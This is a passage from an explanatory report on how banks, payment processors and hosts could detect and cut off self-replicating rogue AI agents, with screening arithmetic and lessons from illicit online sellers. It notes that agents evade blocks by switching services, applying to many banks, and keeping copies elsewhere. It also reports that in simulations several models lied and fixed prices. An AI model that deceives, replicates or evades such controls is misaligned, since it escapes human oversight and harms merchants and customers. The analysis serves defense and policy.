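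Banks also had a reason to cooperate. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for risky merchants and raised its fines, and a bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to offer merchant accounts. Hosting companies face no comparable penalty for renting a processor to an agent that nobody controls.

Even sellers that found another bank paid for the move. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the merchant could lose all of it when the account closed. If that happened within the first 90 days, the spreadsheet business described earlier, with its 40% margin, would lose a quarter of its profit so far, and a business with a 5% margin would lose twice its profit.

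The sellers adapted in several ways. When the study began in 2010, about 90% of drug sales carried the correct category code, but in its last two months almost 70% were disguised as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics. One program that sold software took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. Two others stopped selling the complaining company's software but kept selling other companies' products.

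Some of these tricks drove customers away. One drug program demanded photo identification from new buyers to keep out investigators, and one of its advertisers said only about 10% of his orders now went through. Software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success.

*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found a similar result for services that knock websites offline for a fee. Interfering with their payments limited what they could do and made accepting money riskier.

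A rogue agent would probably be easier to cut off than these sellers in some ways, since it would have less cash and fewer contacts. But paying with cryptocurrency is much easier now than it was in 2012, especially for customers that are software. An agent could also apply to a hundred banks in the time a person takes to apply to one.

### Predictable problems and ordinary-looking customers

Knowing when a rogue agent is likely to get into trouble doesn't necessarily make it easy to find, because honest businesses can get into the same trouble. Suppose that 100 of a million new merchants are rogue agents, and that 80% of the agents and 50% of the honest merchants run short of cash in their first six months. A bank that investigated every merchant that ran short would find one agent in about 6,250 investigations, compared with one in 10,000 if it chose merchants at random.

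The more an agent's difficulties resemble those of ordinary startups, the easier they are to predict, but the harder it is to use them to tell the agent apart from other firms. Useful signs would have to be rare among honest firms, such as fifty shops that share a server and send identically worded emails.

Even a very good test would flag mostly honest firms. Suppose that a screen catches 90% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags only 1% of honest merchants:

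100 × 90% = 90 rogue agents flagged

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 honest merchants flagged

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged merchants would be a rogue agent. A second, equally accurate check on the flagged merchants would leave 81 agents and about 100 honest firms, which is much more manageable. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both might wrongly flag an immigrant who runs a new business at night and has no credit history.

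If an employee spent half an hour on each flagged merchant, the first screen would take about 5,000 hours, or 56 hours for each agent it caught. A large processor with a million new merchants could afford the staff time, but may not think it worthwhile if the agents are small, pay their fees and cause no disputes.

The screen doesn't have to catch every agent to stop a population from growing. In the earlier example of fraud by a rogue agent, each agent earned enough on average to set up 2.25 copies before it was shut down. If banks stopped 90% of the copies from opening an account, each agent would leave only about 0.2 working copies, and the population would die out. Stopping any share above 56% would be enough.

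This changes if copies can keep applying. A copy that applies to ten banks, each with an independent 90% chance of catching it, has a 65% chance of getting at least one account. Each agent would then leave about 1.5 working copies, and the population would grow again. If applying cost nothing, six applications per copy would be enough for growth. A shared list of suspicious applicants would help, since the software maker's campaign worked by following sellers from bank to bank. But an honest merchant listed by mistake might have trouble getting an account anywhere.

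### Honest customers and blocked agents

The response to a warning matters as much as the screen's accuracy. If a processor froze flagged merchants' money for two weeks, many honest firms would struggle to pay their bills, since half of the small firms in one JPMorgan Chase Institute sample had fewer than 15 days' cash. If one in a hundred of the flagged honest merchants closed as a result, stopping 90 agents would put about 100 firms out of business.

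One aim of the April 2026 US proposal is to reduce inappropriate account closures, according to PolicyRisk. Instead of closing an account, a processor could set a low sales limit until it has spoken to someone who accepts responsibility for the business. An honest owner can usually provide that person in a day, while a rogue agent has to steal an identity or recruit someone. This wouldn't stop an agent with a willing accomplice, but it would give investigators a person to question.

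Blocking an agent could also make its behavior worse. An agent that has lost its card processor still has bills to pay, and it may turn to fraud if it can't sell anything. In the real-money trials, some agents responded to sending limits by switching to another service, but there is less evidence that blocking leads honest agents to commit crimes. Several models in the simulations lied and fixed prices without being blocked, so leaving an agent alone doesn't guarantee good conduct either.

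Companies could reduce this risk by acting in the right order. If a bank closes the account first, the agent keeps running, with less money and a stronger reason to get more by other means. If the host or model developer stops the agent first, it can't react unless it has copies elsewhere. However, the bank is more likely to notice something wrong with the business, while the host is better placed to shut down the agent. A bank that suspects a rogue agent would therefore do well to contact the host before closing the account, but it may not know who the host is, and privacy rules may limit what it can share.
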